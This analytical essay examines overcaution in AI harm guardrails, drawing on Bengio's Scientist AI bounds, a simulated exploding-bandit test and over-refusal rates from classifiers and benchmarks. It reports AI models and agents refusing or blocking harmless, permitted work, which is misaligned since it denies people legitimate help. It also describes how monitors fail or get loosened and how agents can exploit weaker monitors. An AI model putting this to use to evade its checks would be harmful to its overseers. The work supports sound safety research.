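Let m_s, m_c and m_l be the numbers of harmful actions missed by the strict, well-calibrated and loosened guardrails, and let q be the probability that the operator loosens the strict one. Installing the strict guardrail then leads on average to (1 − q) · m_s + q · m_l misses. That is more than m_c if

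q > (m_c − m_s) / (m_l − m_s)

With the invented numbers, the break-even probability is (1 − 0) / (4 − 0), or 25%. If the operator is more than 25% likely to loosen the strict guardrail, she would do better to install the well-calibrated one from the start, even if she cares only about safety.

The result depends heavily on how much the inflation has changed the order of the estimates. If inflation only multiplied every estimate by the same factor, the loosened guardrail would miss one harmful action, just like the well-calibrated one. The break-even probability would be 100%, so loosening could never make the strict guardrail the worse choice. If the operator instead switches the guardrail off, all 10 harmful actions get through and the break-even probability drops to 10%.

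The break-even probability also depends on timing, because the strict guardrail protects until someone loosens it. If harmful actions arrive evenly over a year and any loosening happens halfway through, the break-even probability doubles to 50%. If any loosening happens at nine months or later, the strict guardrail does no worse on average than the well-calibrated one, even if loosening is certain.

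The formula also covers users who leave for a system without a guardrail. Let m_u be the number of harmful actions that get through there, here all 10. If a share q of the proposed actions goes through the loosened guardrail and a share f goes to the unguarded system, the strict guardrail does net harm when

q · (m_l − m_s) + f · (m_u − m_s) > m_c − m_s

which with these numbers is 4q + 10f > 1. If nobody loosens the guardrail, it takes only a little over 10% of the actions leaving to cancel its advantage. The two routes also add up: loosening for 15% of actions and departure for another 5% would each fall short of the break-even point alone, but together they exceed it.

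A well-calibrated guardrail will also lose some users. If 5% of actions move from it to the unguarded system, its average number of misses rises from 1 to 1.45, and the strict guardrail is less safe overall only if it loses more than 14.5% of actions. This calculation assumes that harmful actions are as common among those that leave as among those that stay, and it counts every harm equally. If some harms are much worse than others, the comparison should use expected losses instead of counts. A strict guardrail that stops one catastrophe could then be worth having even if it misses several minor harms after it is loosened.

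### Replies in favour of starting strict

A defender of the strict guardrail can object that nobody knows how to build the well-calibrated one, so the real alternative may be a guardrail with missing theories. If that guardrail misses five of the 10 harmful actions, the break-even probability is 5 / 4, or 125%, which is impossible. The strict guardrail would then be safer even if the operator were certain to loosen it. Bengio's preference for spurious theories therefore holds despite the argument about loosening when the only alternative misses more harmful actions than the loosened guardrail would.

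She can also point out that some loosening only removes the error. Operators could test for this without the exact posterior by taking past actions with known outcomes and measuring how often the guardrail gives a harmful action a higher estimate than a harmless one. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor leaves that figure unchanged (unless estimates reach 100%), while changing their order usually lowers it. But the test needs a good number of recorded harmful actions, and the rarest and worst harms have few or none.

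Another reply is that a law could forbid loosening by capping the harm threshold and banning operators from switching the guardrail off. Bengio regards the threshold as a choice for society, and told 80,000 Hours that technical safety is not enough because someone could remove the guardrail. Such a law would help even if it only limited loosening. If it held misses after loosening to two instead of four, the break-even probability would rise from 25% to 50%.

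A developer can impose a similar floor on its customers. Askell and colleagues let businesses that build on Claude adjust its behaviour only within bounds set by Anthropic, and they want Claude to be warier of instructions to unlock behaviour than of instructions to be more careful. This floor does not bind the developer, who can rewrite the rules.

Neither kind of floor stops users from switching to a system it does not cover. In the invented example, even with a perfectly enforced ban on loosening, the strict guardrail would be worse than the well-calibrated one if more than 10% of actions moved to an unguarded rival. The rival may be in another country. Bengio says governments hesitate to regulate for fear of giving foreign competitors an advantage, so he calls for international agreements.

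The operator could also start with a strict guardrail and relax it as evidence comes in. This differs from loosening it under pressure because the data, rather than complaints, determine what it allows. Bengio and colleagues prove that if observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, and the true theory has some prior weight, the posterior eventually settles on that theory. Other theories then drop off the list, and the guardrail blocks less with the threshold unchanged. If 20% were the correct weight for the theory that flushing is dangerous, one more quiet flush would reduce it to about 15%. The estimated risk would fall from 6% to 4.5%, and the guardrail would allow the next flush.

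But while the guardrail blocks every flush, nobody can observe another uneventful one, so the theory keeps its weight and the flushes stay blocked. Someone has to supply the missing evidence, such as a human engineer who flushes the pipes under supervision. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. They also concede that it is unrealistic to assume independent observations from an unchanging source. Without that assumption, their guarantee ensures that the true theory stays on the list, but not that the false ones are removed.

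Evidence helps less against posterior error. In the original waterworks example, the network gave the theory a weight of 20% despite 40 quiet flushes in the logs. Another 40 might change little unless someone also corrected the network. In that case, a schedule that relaxed the guardrail only as the estimates fell would leave the flush blocked, and the manager would still have the same reasons to raise the threshold herself.

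## The view that overcaution can be reduced without losing the safety bound

On a third view, designers can remove much of a guardrail's needless blocking and keep its safety guarantee. In both Bengio's defence of overcaution and the argument about loosening, that blocking is a necessary result of the guarantee. The first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list in their 2024 paper is whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it, and whether anyone can limit how much its caution hampers the agent. Their guarantee covers only underestimation, so a guardrail that gave every action a 100% chance of harm would also meet it.

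The same paper shows that a bound can be tightened with no loss of confidence. It first proves a weaker bound, which multiplies each theory's weight by its harm estimate and divides the product by δ · P(τ*). At 95% confidence, if the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand, this division is the same as multiplying by 20,000. A theory with a weight of 1% and a harm estimate of 1% gives an upper bound of 200%, which is useless. Under the cautious-theory rule, the same theory contributes only its 1% estimate, and the confidence is still 95%.

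The list of plausible theories also gets shorter as the posterior sharpens, even if nobody changes the plausibility cutoff α. If the leading theory has weight w, the list can hold at most

1 + ln(w) / ln(1 − α)

theories. With α at 0.00005, that is about 14,000 theories when w is 50%, about 200 when w is 99%, and 21 when w is 99.9%. A shorter list gives fewer theories the chance to block a harmless action. The guarantee survives only if the data justify the higher weight, because a network that dropped plausible theories would have a short list as well.

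Raising the cutoff α to reduce overcaution makes the guardrail less cautious about the actions it is most important to block. In the slot-machine experiment, each of the 1,024 strings had the same prior, so the guarantee provides no assurance once α is above about 0.001. The guarantee looks pessimistic in practice because, at larger cutoffs, the highest estimate on the list still exceeded the true risk much more often than required, but those overestimates came from the less dangerous actions.

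### Testing theories and spending more computation

Developers can test sampled theories against the data, as Bengio proposes, or train for longer. Both should bring the estimates closer to the exact posterior, and a guardrail with more accurate estimates needs a smaller safety margin. Suppose an estimate Q always lies within e of the exact posterior probability P. If the guardrail allows an action only when Q + e is at most C, then P is also at most C for that action. With C at 5% and e at four percentage points, the guardrail can allow only actions with estimates up to 1%. If more training cuts e to one point, it can allow estimates up to 4% and still keep P at or below 5%. Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument in their 2026 paper, where the error shrinks as computation grows and the bound holds with high probability.

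Using the same margin for every action is wasteful if the predictor is accurate on most of them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor could give a confidence interval with each probability, and the system could reject questions when the interval shows that the answer is unreliable. Routine flushes would then need only a narrow margin. This approach depends on how accurately the network estimates its own errors, and the 2026 paper leaves for future work a guardrail threshold that adapts to estimated error.

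The system can also do more computation when it makes a decision. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might bear on a question, and the predictor assigns them probabilities and averages over them. Sampling more of these statements makes the average less noisy but doesn't correct an inflated weight in the predictor, because the same predictor supplies the probabilities.

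None of this removes a theory that the data can't rule out. Suppose a false theory agrees with the true one except that it gives flushing a 30% chance of cutting off the hospital when the backup pump is off. The pump was on during every flush in the logs, so both theories give the logs the same probability and their relative weights stay the same. If the false theory starts with a tenth of the weight, it still has a tenth after 40 flushes or 40,000. On the first day with the pump off, the averaging rule estimates a 3% risk and allows the flush, while the cautious-theory rule uses the false theory's 30% estimate and blocks it. More computation would not change these estimates, because the posterior is already exact.

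Bengio and colleagues warned that theories like this can remain plausible however much data is collected. Their proof that the posterior converges on the true theory doesn't cover them, because it assumes that any two theories predict different observations.

Some untested theories are worth keeping. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which H means that harm occurred with one in which H means that somebody recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well. With a low enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep considering both, and the theory about actual harm can then lead it to block an action that would tamper with the records. A developer who removed every pessimistic theory that lacked direct evidence could lose this protection.

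Only a new kind of observation can settle such cases. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview of the design, explains that when two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over both and has no drive to run an experiment. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers could build an agent on top of the system to choose experiments by how much they should reduce uncertainty, with the guardrail screening out harmful ones. At the waterworks, though, the obvious experiment is a flush with the pump off, which the cautious-theory rule blocks.

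### Learning from a mentor

An engineer could supply the missing observation by flushing the pipe with the pump off while a tanker stands by at the hospital. The false theory predicts a 30% chance of harm, so each flush without harm multiplies its odds by 0.7. With α at 0.00005, it takes 22 such flushes to remove the theory from the list. A lower predicted risk takes longer to rule out, and at 6% the engineer would need 125 flushes.

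For their suggestion of a mentor, Bengio and colleagues cite earlier work by one of them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that learns from rewards. The agent works in three steps:

1. It ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight passes a set level. A higher level makes the agent more pessimistic, because it keeps more models.
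2. It looks for the plan with the highest expected reward under whichever of those models is worst for that plan.
3. It compares this worst-case forecast with an estimate of what the mentor would achieve, and hands the decision to the mentor if the mentor looks sufficiently better.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position, while the probability that the agent hands over to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid causing events of a kind that has never happened before.

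The first result limits how much usefulness is lost to overcaution, because in the long run the agent's pessimism cannot make it less useful than the engineer. If she flushes the pipes without trouble, a pessimistic agent that would rather leave them alone will keep handing the job to her and learn from what happens. But the result doesn't guarantee that the agent will do better than she does, even if the waterworks bought it for that purpose. It also doesn't limit how long she has to be on call.

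The floor also depends on the agent's situation. If the agent has already wrecked the pipes, the engineer would do badly from there too, so the agent can easily match her. The separate safety result matters for this reason.

The proofs assume that the agent has unlimited computing power and that the possibilities it considers include both the true model of the world and the mentor's way of acting. The safety result also assumes, roughly, that the agent considers models in which an unprecedented event ruins all later reward. Cohen and Hutter prove these results for an agent that chooses its own actions. Bengio and colleagues don't prove a matching result for their guardrail, which only vetoes another system's actions.

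### Comparing acting with abstaining

A guardrail sometimes blocks an action because it counts risks that exist whatever the agent does. Suppose an old water main has a 5% chance of bursting and cutting off the hospital this week, and the flush raises the total to 6%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold blocks the flush, although this only lowers the risk from 6% to 5%.

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe in 2026 avoids this by comparing the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Let p₁ be the estimated chance of harm if the system releases its answer and p₀ the chance if it abstains. The guardrail withholds the answer if

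ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] ≥ θ

The paper writes θ as α, but this threshold is unrelated to the plausibility cutoff and does not affect which theories the guardrail uses. For the flush, the difference is 0.19, so the flush goes ahead with θ at 0.5.

This rule fails when a predictor hedges by giving the same probability of harm, such as 50%, whether or not the system acts. The difference is then zero, so any θ above zero allows every action. If θ is zero, the rule blocks every action, because a tie counts as reaching the threshold. The same predictor passes the test of epistemic caution, and its 50% estimates would make a guardrail with a fixed 5% threshold block every action.

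Partial hedging causes a similar failure. Suppose that under the exact posterior an action raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, a difference of 2.3 in log-odds. If spurious theories take 20% of the weight and predict a 50% chance of harm either way, the estimates become 10.1% without the action and 10.8% with it, and the difference shrinks to 0.08. With θ at 0.5, the guardrail should stop the action but allows it. Under this rule, spurious theories therefore make the guardrail more cautious only if they predict more harm from acting than from abstaining.

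The danger is limited in the paper's own setting, where the guardrail mainly checks the predictor's answers, because a predictor that answers 50% to everything would release little that anyone could use for harm. The problem is serious when the guardrail screens the actions of a separate, capable agent, which the design also permits. Bengio and colleagues require training to include the harm questions that the guardrail will ask. A predictor that reached the exact posterior on those questions would not hedge this way, but the paper offers no such assurance for a predictor partway through training.

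Using log-odds also creates a new source of overcaution. An action that raises a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 produces the same difference of 2.3, so the guardrail would stop it even though hardly anyone would object to the risk. The method in the paper clips extreme probabilities to avoid infinite values. Clipping at one in 10,000 would make the two risks equal, and the guardrail would allow the action, but the paper doesn't give a threshold.

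Small increases can also add up. If 30 releases each added 0.1 to the log-odds of the same harm, they would multiply its odds by about 20, raising a 0.1% risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over 100 releases leaves 0.005 for each, which could bring back much of the needless blocking.

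The rule also assumes that withholding is the conservative choice and leads to inaction. Where abstaining is risky, the paper calls for a separate analysis of the threshold. An agent also needs a conservative default action that the guardrail can compare other actions with. For a contaminated pipe, someone must first decide whether that default is leaving it alone, closing it off or calling the engineer.

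### Cheaper responses than refusal

A false block makes a system less useful mainly because nothing happens in place of the blocked action. In the 2026 design, withholding an answer can trigger a safe fallback policy, which the paper does not specify. The system could, for example, ask for more information, pass the task to a weaker model or send the case to a person.

Asking helps when the doubt is about the situation. Suppose the guardrail assigns a 50% chance to the backup pump being on. The theory that flushing is dangerous with the pump off then predicts a 15% risk of harm, which is enough to block the flush. If the agent asks and learns that the pump is on, the same theory predicts no harm and the flush can go ahead. The guarantee still holds because the guardrail applies the same rule to better information. If the pump were off, asking would not help, because the remaining doubt would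 be about the theory itself.

A weaker model can help when the danger comes from how capable the answer is. A chemistry student whose question resembles a dangerous request could still get a textbook explanation. But if the weaker model proposes the same flush, the risk is the same, and the guardrail should block it again.

Sending cases to a person changes the economics more than one might expect. Let k be the cost of a review, and suppose the reviewer always judges correctly. With V as the value of acting and L as the loss from harm, review is better than simply allowing the action when

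p > k / (L − V)

The flush in the earlier example was worth €2,000 and risked a €10 million loss, so without a reviewer the guardrail should block it if the risk of that loss exceeds one in 5,000. If a review costs €100, the guardrail should call the reviewer when the risk exceeds one in 100,000. That threshold is a twentieth of the earlier one, yet each false alarm costs €100 instead of €2,000. The manager gets more protection and has less reason to loosen the guardrail.

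Real reviewers make mistakes. A reviewer who approves a tenth of the harmful flushes can still handle the moderately risky cases, but the guardrail should block flushes with a risk above about 0.19% outright. Near the bottom of the range, she would see almost 100,000 harmless flushes for every harmful one and would be unlikely to stay alert.

### What Bengio says about cost and competitiveness

These remedies use extra computation or people's time, so whether companies adopt them depends partly on what the underlying system costs. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he doesn't expect training a Scientist AI to cost significantly more than training a current model. Developers can keep the same network design and training techniques, and would change only the training objective and how they process the data.

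Bengio also expects the Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power, because it would reason in a more structured way and its grasp of causes should help it in situations unlike its training data. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would presumably invest in the approach if it promised better models. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that the system would be more capable.

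Bengio's planned tests could supply some evidence. One is to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. Another is to fine-tune a larger existing model, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. He thinks the result would probably still be safe enough. A guardrail built this way could be useful, but it would lack the safety bound that these remedies are meant to preserve.

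Any loss of capability will be difficult to measure. Bengio said his team found that a little fine-tuning on anything lowers the benchmark scores of most open-weight models, probably because their developers had overfitted them to the benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training would therefore not show that the new objective caused the drop.

It is also unclear how much computing power a guardrail can save by specialising in assessing harm, because Bengio warned that an agent can find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself.

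Wiblin raised the possibility that the predictor would answer "I don't know" all the time. Bengio accepts that answer where there is little data, so a guardrail would be more useful to customers whose work the data cover well. Wiblin suggested banking and the military as early markets, and Bengio agreed that early versions would probably go to such high-risk fields, where demand for reliability is greatest and any loss of capability would do the least commercial damage.

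### If the true theory is not among those considered

The guarantee assumes that the true theory is among those the guardrail considers. The 2024 proofs assume it has nonzero prior probability, and the 2026 paper requires at least one fully correct causal model among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

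The closest theory can be badly wrong about a particular action. Suppose flushing cuts off the hospital 40% of the time in a hard frost and never otherwise, and 2% of flushes happen in a hard frost, so 0.8% of all flushes cause harm. The guardrail includes only theories in which the risk is the same all year, at 0%, 1%, 5% or 30%. As the logs grow, almost all the weight moves to the 1% theory. In a hard frost, the guardrail then estimates a 1% risk and allows a flush whose actual risk is 40%.

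The cautious-theory rule would have blocked that flush earlier, while the 30% theory was still on the list. The theory was false, and the data were good evidence against it, but it happened to protect the hospital. Removing false pessimistic theories can therefore make the guardrail less safe when the true theory is missing, which weakens the case that overcaution can be reduced without losing safety.

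Bengio and colleagues reply in 2026 that their candidate theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. This makes it more plausible that the true theory is among them, but it also makes overcaution harder to control. If the prior halves with every extra bit, a true theory 100 bits long (about a dozen characters of text) starts with a weight of about 8 × 10^−31. For 95% confidence, the cutoff α would have to be below 4 × 10^−32, which can admit an immense number of pessimistic theories.

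The 2026 safety argument also measures harm against the posterior instead of the real world. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. In 2024 they proposed looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people reason cautiously about what could go wrong without a complete theory of the world. Such a bound might need only a correct account of frost and pipes, but they left finding one as an open problem.

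## How much harmless activity an overcautious guardrail blocks

Bengio and colleagues tested their blocking rules on a simulated slot machine that explodes when it pays out too much. They call it an exploding bandit, after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player must find which of several levers pays best. The experiment is small, but its designers knew the true risk of every action, which makes it a rare chance to see how often a guardrail that weighs theories blocks actions needlessly.

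### The exploding bandit

The machine has ten arms, and each arm has some of ten possible features. The computer draws the features at random at the start of each episode and shows them to the agent. It also draws a hidden string of ten yes-or-no values, v*, which determines which features pay. If f is an arm's own string of ones and zeros, then

average reward of the arm = f · v*

which is simply the number of its features that pay. Each pull adds random noise with a variance of 1. Every pull therefore carries some evidence about v*, and so about the other nine arms. The 1,024 possible strings are the theories, and all of them start with the same weight.

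The agent favours arms with higher expected rewards, and is about 1.65 times as likely to pull an arm as one it expects to yield a point less. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit E, set at the average reward one would expect from the best arm. The episode ends after an explosion, which Bengio and colleagues count as a death, or after 25 pulls. Before each pull, the guardrail can block arms, and the episode also ends if it blocks all ten.

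Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several values of the harm threshold C:

- The averaging guardrail uses the averaging rule.
- The cautious-theory guardrail uses the cautious-theory rule, at many values of the plausibility cutoff α.
- The single-theory guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm, and blocks the arm if that theory's harm probability is above C.
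- The cheating guardrail knows v* and compares the true harm probability with C.

Under the cheating guardrail, the agent almost never died when C was small, but it died often when C was 0.1. Even a known risk adds up over an episode. If every pull had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, about 93% of full-length episodes would end in one. Under the averaging guardrail, the agent never died when C was small. It died often at larger values, and it generally earned less than under the cheating guardrail.

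The cautious-theory guardrail's results depended almost entirely on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and the agent often died. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 and the highest values of α, the agent died so early that its reward began to fall. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, which kept both deaths and reward low. At values in between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The single-theory guardrail was about as restrictive as the cautious-theory guardrail with a low α.

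### Why a low cutoff blocks nearly everything

The size of the effect can be calculated for the first pull, before the agent has any evidence. The average of E over all possible machines is about 4.1. At that value, an arm with an average reward of 2 has a 1.7% chance of exploding when pulled. The chance rises to 13% for an average reward of 3 and 45% for 4. With C at 0.1, the cheating guardrail allows arms with an average reward of 2 or less.

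When α is at most 1/1,024, the cautious-theory guardrail uses all 1,024 theories. Under one of them, every feature adds to the reward, so the guardrail evaluates each arm as if all its features did. It therefore allows only arms with two features or fewer, while the averaging guardrail allows arms with up to four.

| Guardrail on the first pull, with C = 0.1 | Arms allowed | Share of acceptable arms allowed | Episodes that end before the first pull |
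|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 53% | 100% | 3% |
| Averaging | 38% | 57% | 1% |
| Cautious-theory, α at most 1/1,024 | 5% | 10% | 57% |

An arm is "acceptable" here if the cheating guardrail would allow it. The cautious-theory guardrail blocks nine out of ten acceptable arms, and in more than half of the episodes it prevents the agent from pulling any arm. The averaging guardrail blocks fewer acceptable arms, but about a fifth of the arms it allows are unacceptable.

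The same reasoning explains why the single-theory guardrail was so strict. When all theories have equal weight, the most pessimistic theory has the highest product of weight and harm, so on the first pull this guardrail makes the same decisions as the cautious-theory guardrail with a low cutoff.

Higher cutoffs can exclude the true theory at the start. With α at 0.1, the list holds only ten of the 1,024 equally plausible theories, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking order, so the true theory has about a 1% chance of being on it.

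### Where the overestimates fall

At high cutoffs, the highest estimate on the list was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, while the overestimates fell on safer arms. Bengio and colleagues measured this over 10,000 episodes in which the agent pulled arms at random, with no guardrail or explosions to stop it.

The way the features combine probably accounts for this. An arm with an average reward of 4, which is close to a 50% risk, has four features that add to the reward and, on average, two that don't. A theory that is wrong about one of these features is twice as likely to make the arm look safer as more dangerous. An arm with an average reward of 1 has one feature that adds to the reward and, on average, three that don't, so the same kind of mistake usually makes it look more dangerous. When the guardrail uses only a few theories, these errors pull its risk estimates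 towards the middle, making it too lenient with dangerous arms and too strict with safe ones. An operator who raised the cutoff to stop false blocks could end up allowing dangerous arms while still blocking safe ones.

### What the bandit cannot measure

Because the computer used the exact posterior, none of the blocking came from mass-covering error. An inflated posterior would come on top of that.

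Bengio and colleagues also deliberately tied harm to reward, to imitate a business whose profits conflict with safety. The arms with the highest rewards are always the most explosive, so the agent loses a lot of reward even under a perfect guardrail. Overcaution is therefore more fairly measured by comparing a guardrail with this perfect, "cheating" one than with no guardrail. Many real tasks don't link reward to harm in this way. Flushing a pipe at the waterworks, for example, is not more dangerous because it is more useful.

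The obvious next experiment is to put an approximate posterior into the same guardrail, make the posterior too wide or too narrow by a known amount, and count the harmless actions the guardrail blocks. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, although the bandit's code is public and the change would be small. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) similarly reports that roboticists have ways to reason about when a conservative approximation preserves safety, but that researchers have not yet applied them systematically to large AI models.

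Several experiments come close to measuring how much harmless activity an overcautious guardrail blocks. One of them, *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019), tested bandit algorithms whose posteriors made them explore too much or too little. Forcing extra exploration helped the algorithms that explored too little but not the one that explored too much. If this result carries over to guardrails, gathering more data would be a poor way to correct an inflated posterior. But the experiment included no harmful actions or guardrail, and it measured only lost reward.

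Other studies have varied something inside a real safety filter, but not the width of the posterior. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three ways of sampling 30 models of the world for a learning system that must respect a safety constraint. All three gave similar returns, and only one led to any violations, which were small. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), a robot's filter steps in when it cannot find a safe plan, so a more thorough search reduces needless interventions. That filter approximates a distribution over plans, not over theories. The same is true of *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026), whose chatbot must meet a safety bound under every candidate model of its user.

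The closest proposal to the cautious-theory rule is a gate for software agents in *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026), which would allow an action only if it looked beneficial under every candidate account of cause and effect. Rovai tested the gate with only one candidate, so there were no more pessimistic accounts that could block an action. His scoring does penalize overcaution, however. A policy of refusing every action scored 0.99 points per action, against 2.76 for a gate given the true effects. The refusal policy did that well because roughly half the actions were harmful and the penalty for a missed opportunity was only 30% of the benefit forgone. With a 100% penalty, it would have scored about zero. Any estimate of the usefulness lost to overcaution depends on a choice like the size of this penalty.

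### Refusals on ordinary traffic

For real users, the best figures come from Anthropic's filters for Claude, which are trained classifiers and do not weigh theories.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. An early prototype, designed primarily to resist attack, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74%. A further version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, so the figure could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2 points by chance. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

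The fall from 44% to below 2% came from better training data and new thresholds. Sharma and colleagues widened the list of permitted subjects and varied the training examples more. They also looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed ceilings, such as an extra 0.5% on one public collection of multi-turn chats. They therefore partly chose the false-block rate in advance. With a guardrail that weighs theories, the operator instead chooses a tolerable risk of harm, and that choice determines how many actions the guardrail blocks.

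A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported on four designs.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
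| Final system, with a probe of the model's internal activity as the first check | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system's filter ran in the background for a month of traffic in December 2025 and would have refused one query in 2,000, or 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filter adds about 1% to the computing required, and describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The two baselines probably come from different versions of the filter or different samples of traffic. The 0.05% includes any flagged queries that deserved to be blocked, so the share of false blocks is at most 0.05%.

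The first check sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, or roughly 110 exchanges for every one the system refuses. It can be very overcautious because a false alarm uses a little computing time instead of causing a refusal.

Checking an agent's actions may take more computing power than checking chats. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in external deployment, and according to *Exstill* (2026), the company says this requires significant compute.

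An average over all traffic can also hide heavy blocking in a few fields. Most people never ask about toxins, so a filter can refuse many biologists and still have a tiny overall rate. Claude Fable 5's filter at first sent even the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported in June 2026. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models harmless and toxic biological sequences to screen:

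| Model | Harmless sequences refused | Toxic sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |

Opus 4.8 refused less than a fifth as many harmless sequences as Sonnet 5. It also refused slightly fewer toxic ones, but that difference is within the margin of error. This somewhat supports the view that designers can remove much of the overcaution with little loss of safety, at least when they start from a crude filter. However, a refusal doesn't prove that the model detected the danger.

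### Tests built to provoke needless refusals

Researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with prompts written to look dangerous. The resulting percentages measure how a model handles hard cases and are not comparable to rates on ordinary traffic.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from public test sets, 5,914 of them harmless, and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, meaning they have become too easy for text chat models. Models that listen to audio do far worse. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries that seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. All the models refused less when they also got a written description of the background, so the problem was partly that they made poor use of the context in the recording.

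Adding defences to a model can make it overcautious again. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that one method of strengthening a model's safety training often made it reject harmless queries at double-digit rates, while the paper's own method kept the rate near zero.

Over-refusal is harder to assess in agents because most tests were not designed to measure it. *AgentBoundary* (2026) notes that AgentBench, WebArena and ToolSandbox, three widely used tests of whether agents complete their tasks, do not measure it. Where researchers have measured it, the results vary widely. On the harmless tasks in the AgentHarm test, agents without extra protection rarely refused, but *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that every defence it tested raised refusals substantially. Much of the fall in the agents' scores came from these refusals rather than from failures at tasks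 they attempted.

*SkillShield* (2026) suggests that broad rules block more harmless activity than narrow ones. It added written security rules to the instructions of six models and gave them 731 harmless programming tasks. Rules written in advance, which mostly named specific dangerous commands, led to refusals in 0.11% to 0.14% of cases on average. Rules distilled from earlier failures were broader, and one set led one model to refuse in 16.3% of cases, compared with 0.27% under the narrow rules. The broad rules relied on warning signs that harmless tasks can share. A spurious theory blocks harmless actions for much the same reason. The test only measured whether a model declined a task at the outset, so it would miss blocks that an agent runs into after starting.

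### How small error rates add up over a long task

Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and an agent needs 100 actions to finish a harmless task. If the errors are independent, the chance that nothing interrupts the task is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The table applies the same formula to some of the rates above. Those rates are for chats and single requests, so the results only illustrate how fast errors build up.

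| False blocks per action | 100 actions without interruption | 1,000 actions without interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.38% | 68% | 2% |
| 0.14% | 87% | 25% |
| 0.05% | 95% | 61% |

A rate that a chat user would hardly notice can therefore stop a long-running agent more often than not.

In practice the errors would probably cluster. If a spurious theory implies that flushing pipes is dangerous, the guardrail blocks every flush and allows other work. More tasks then run without interruption than the formula predicts, but a task that needs a flush never finishes, however often the agent retries.

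Long tasks also call for a stricter guardrail, because the risk of harm builds up in the same way. To keep the total risk over 100 actions below 5%, an operator can allow each action a risk of only about 0.05%. The operator therefore has to lower the harm threshold on long tasks, where false blocks do the most damage.

Measuring harm per action can conceal this. If an agent takes 100 actions and the last one does harm, the rate is 1% per action, even if every single task ends that way. *G-CARB* (2026) therefore sets a limit on harm per task, and shows what such a limit costs when a harmful step and a harmless one look identical to the guardrail. If a share p of tasks would end in harm without a guardrail and the operator wants at most c, the guardrail has to block the harmless step with a probability of at least

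1 − c/p

A guardrail that cannot distinguish a harmful step from a harmless one must block the harmless step at least 90% of the time to cut harm from 10% of tasks to 1%. To block the harmless step less often without allowing more harm, it needs information that distinguishes the two.

### Why most blocks are mistakes when harm is rare

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests it blocks, on average, 0.95 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones. The share of blocks that are correct is

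0.95 / (0.95 + 500) ≈ 0.2%

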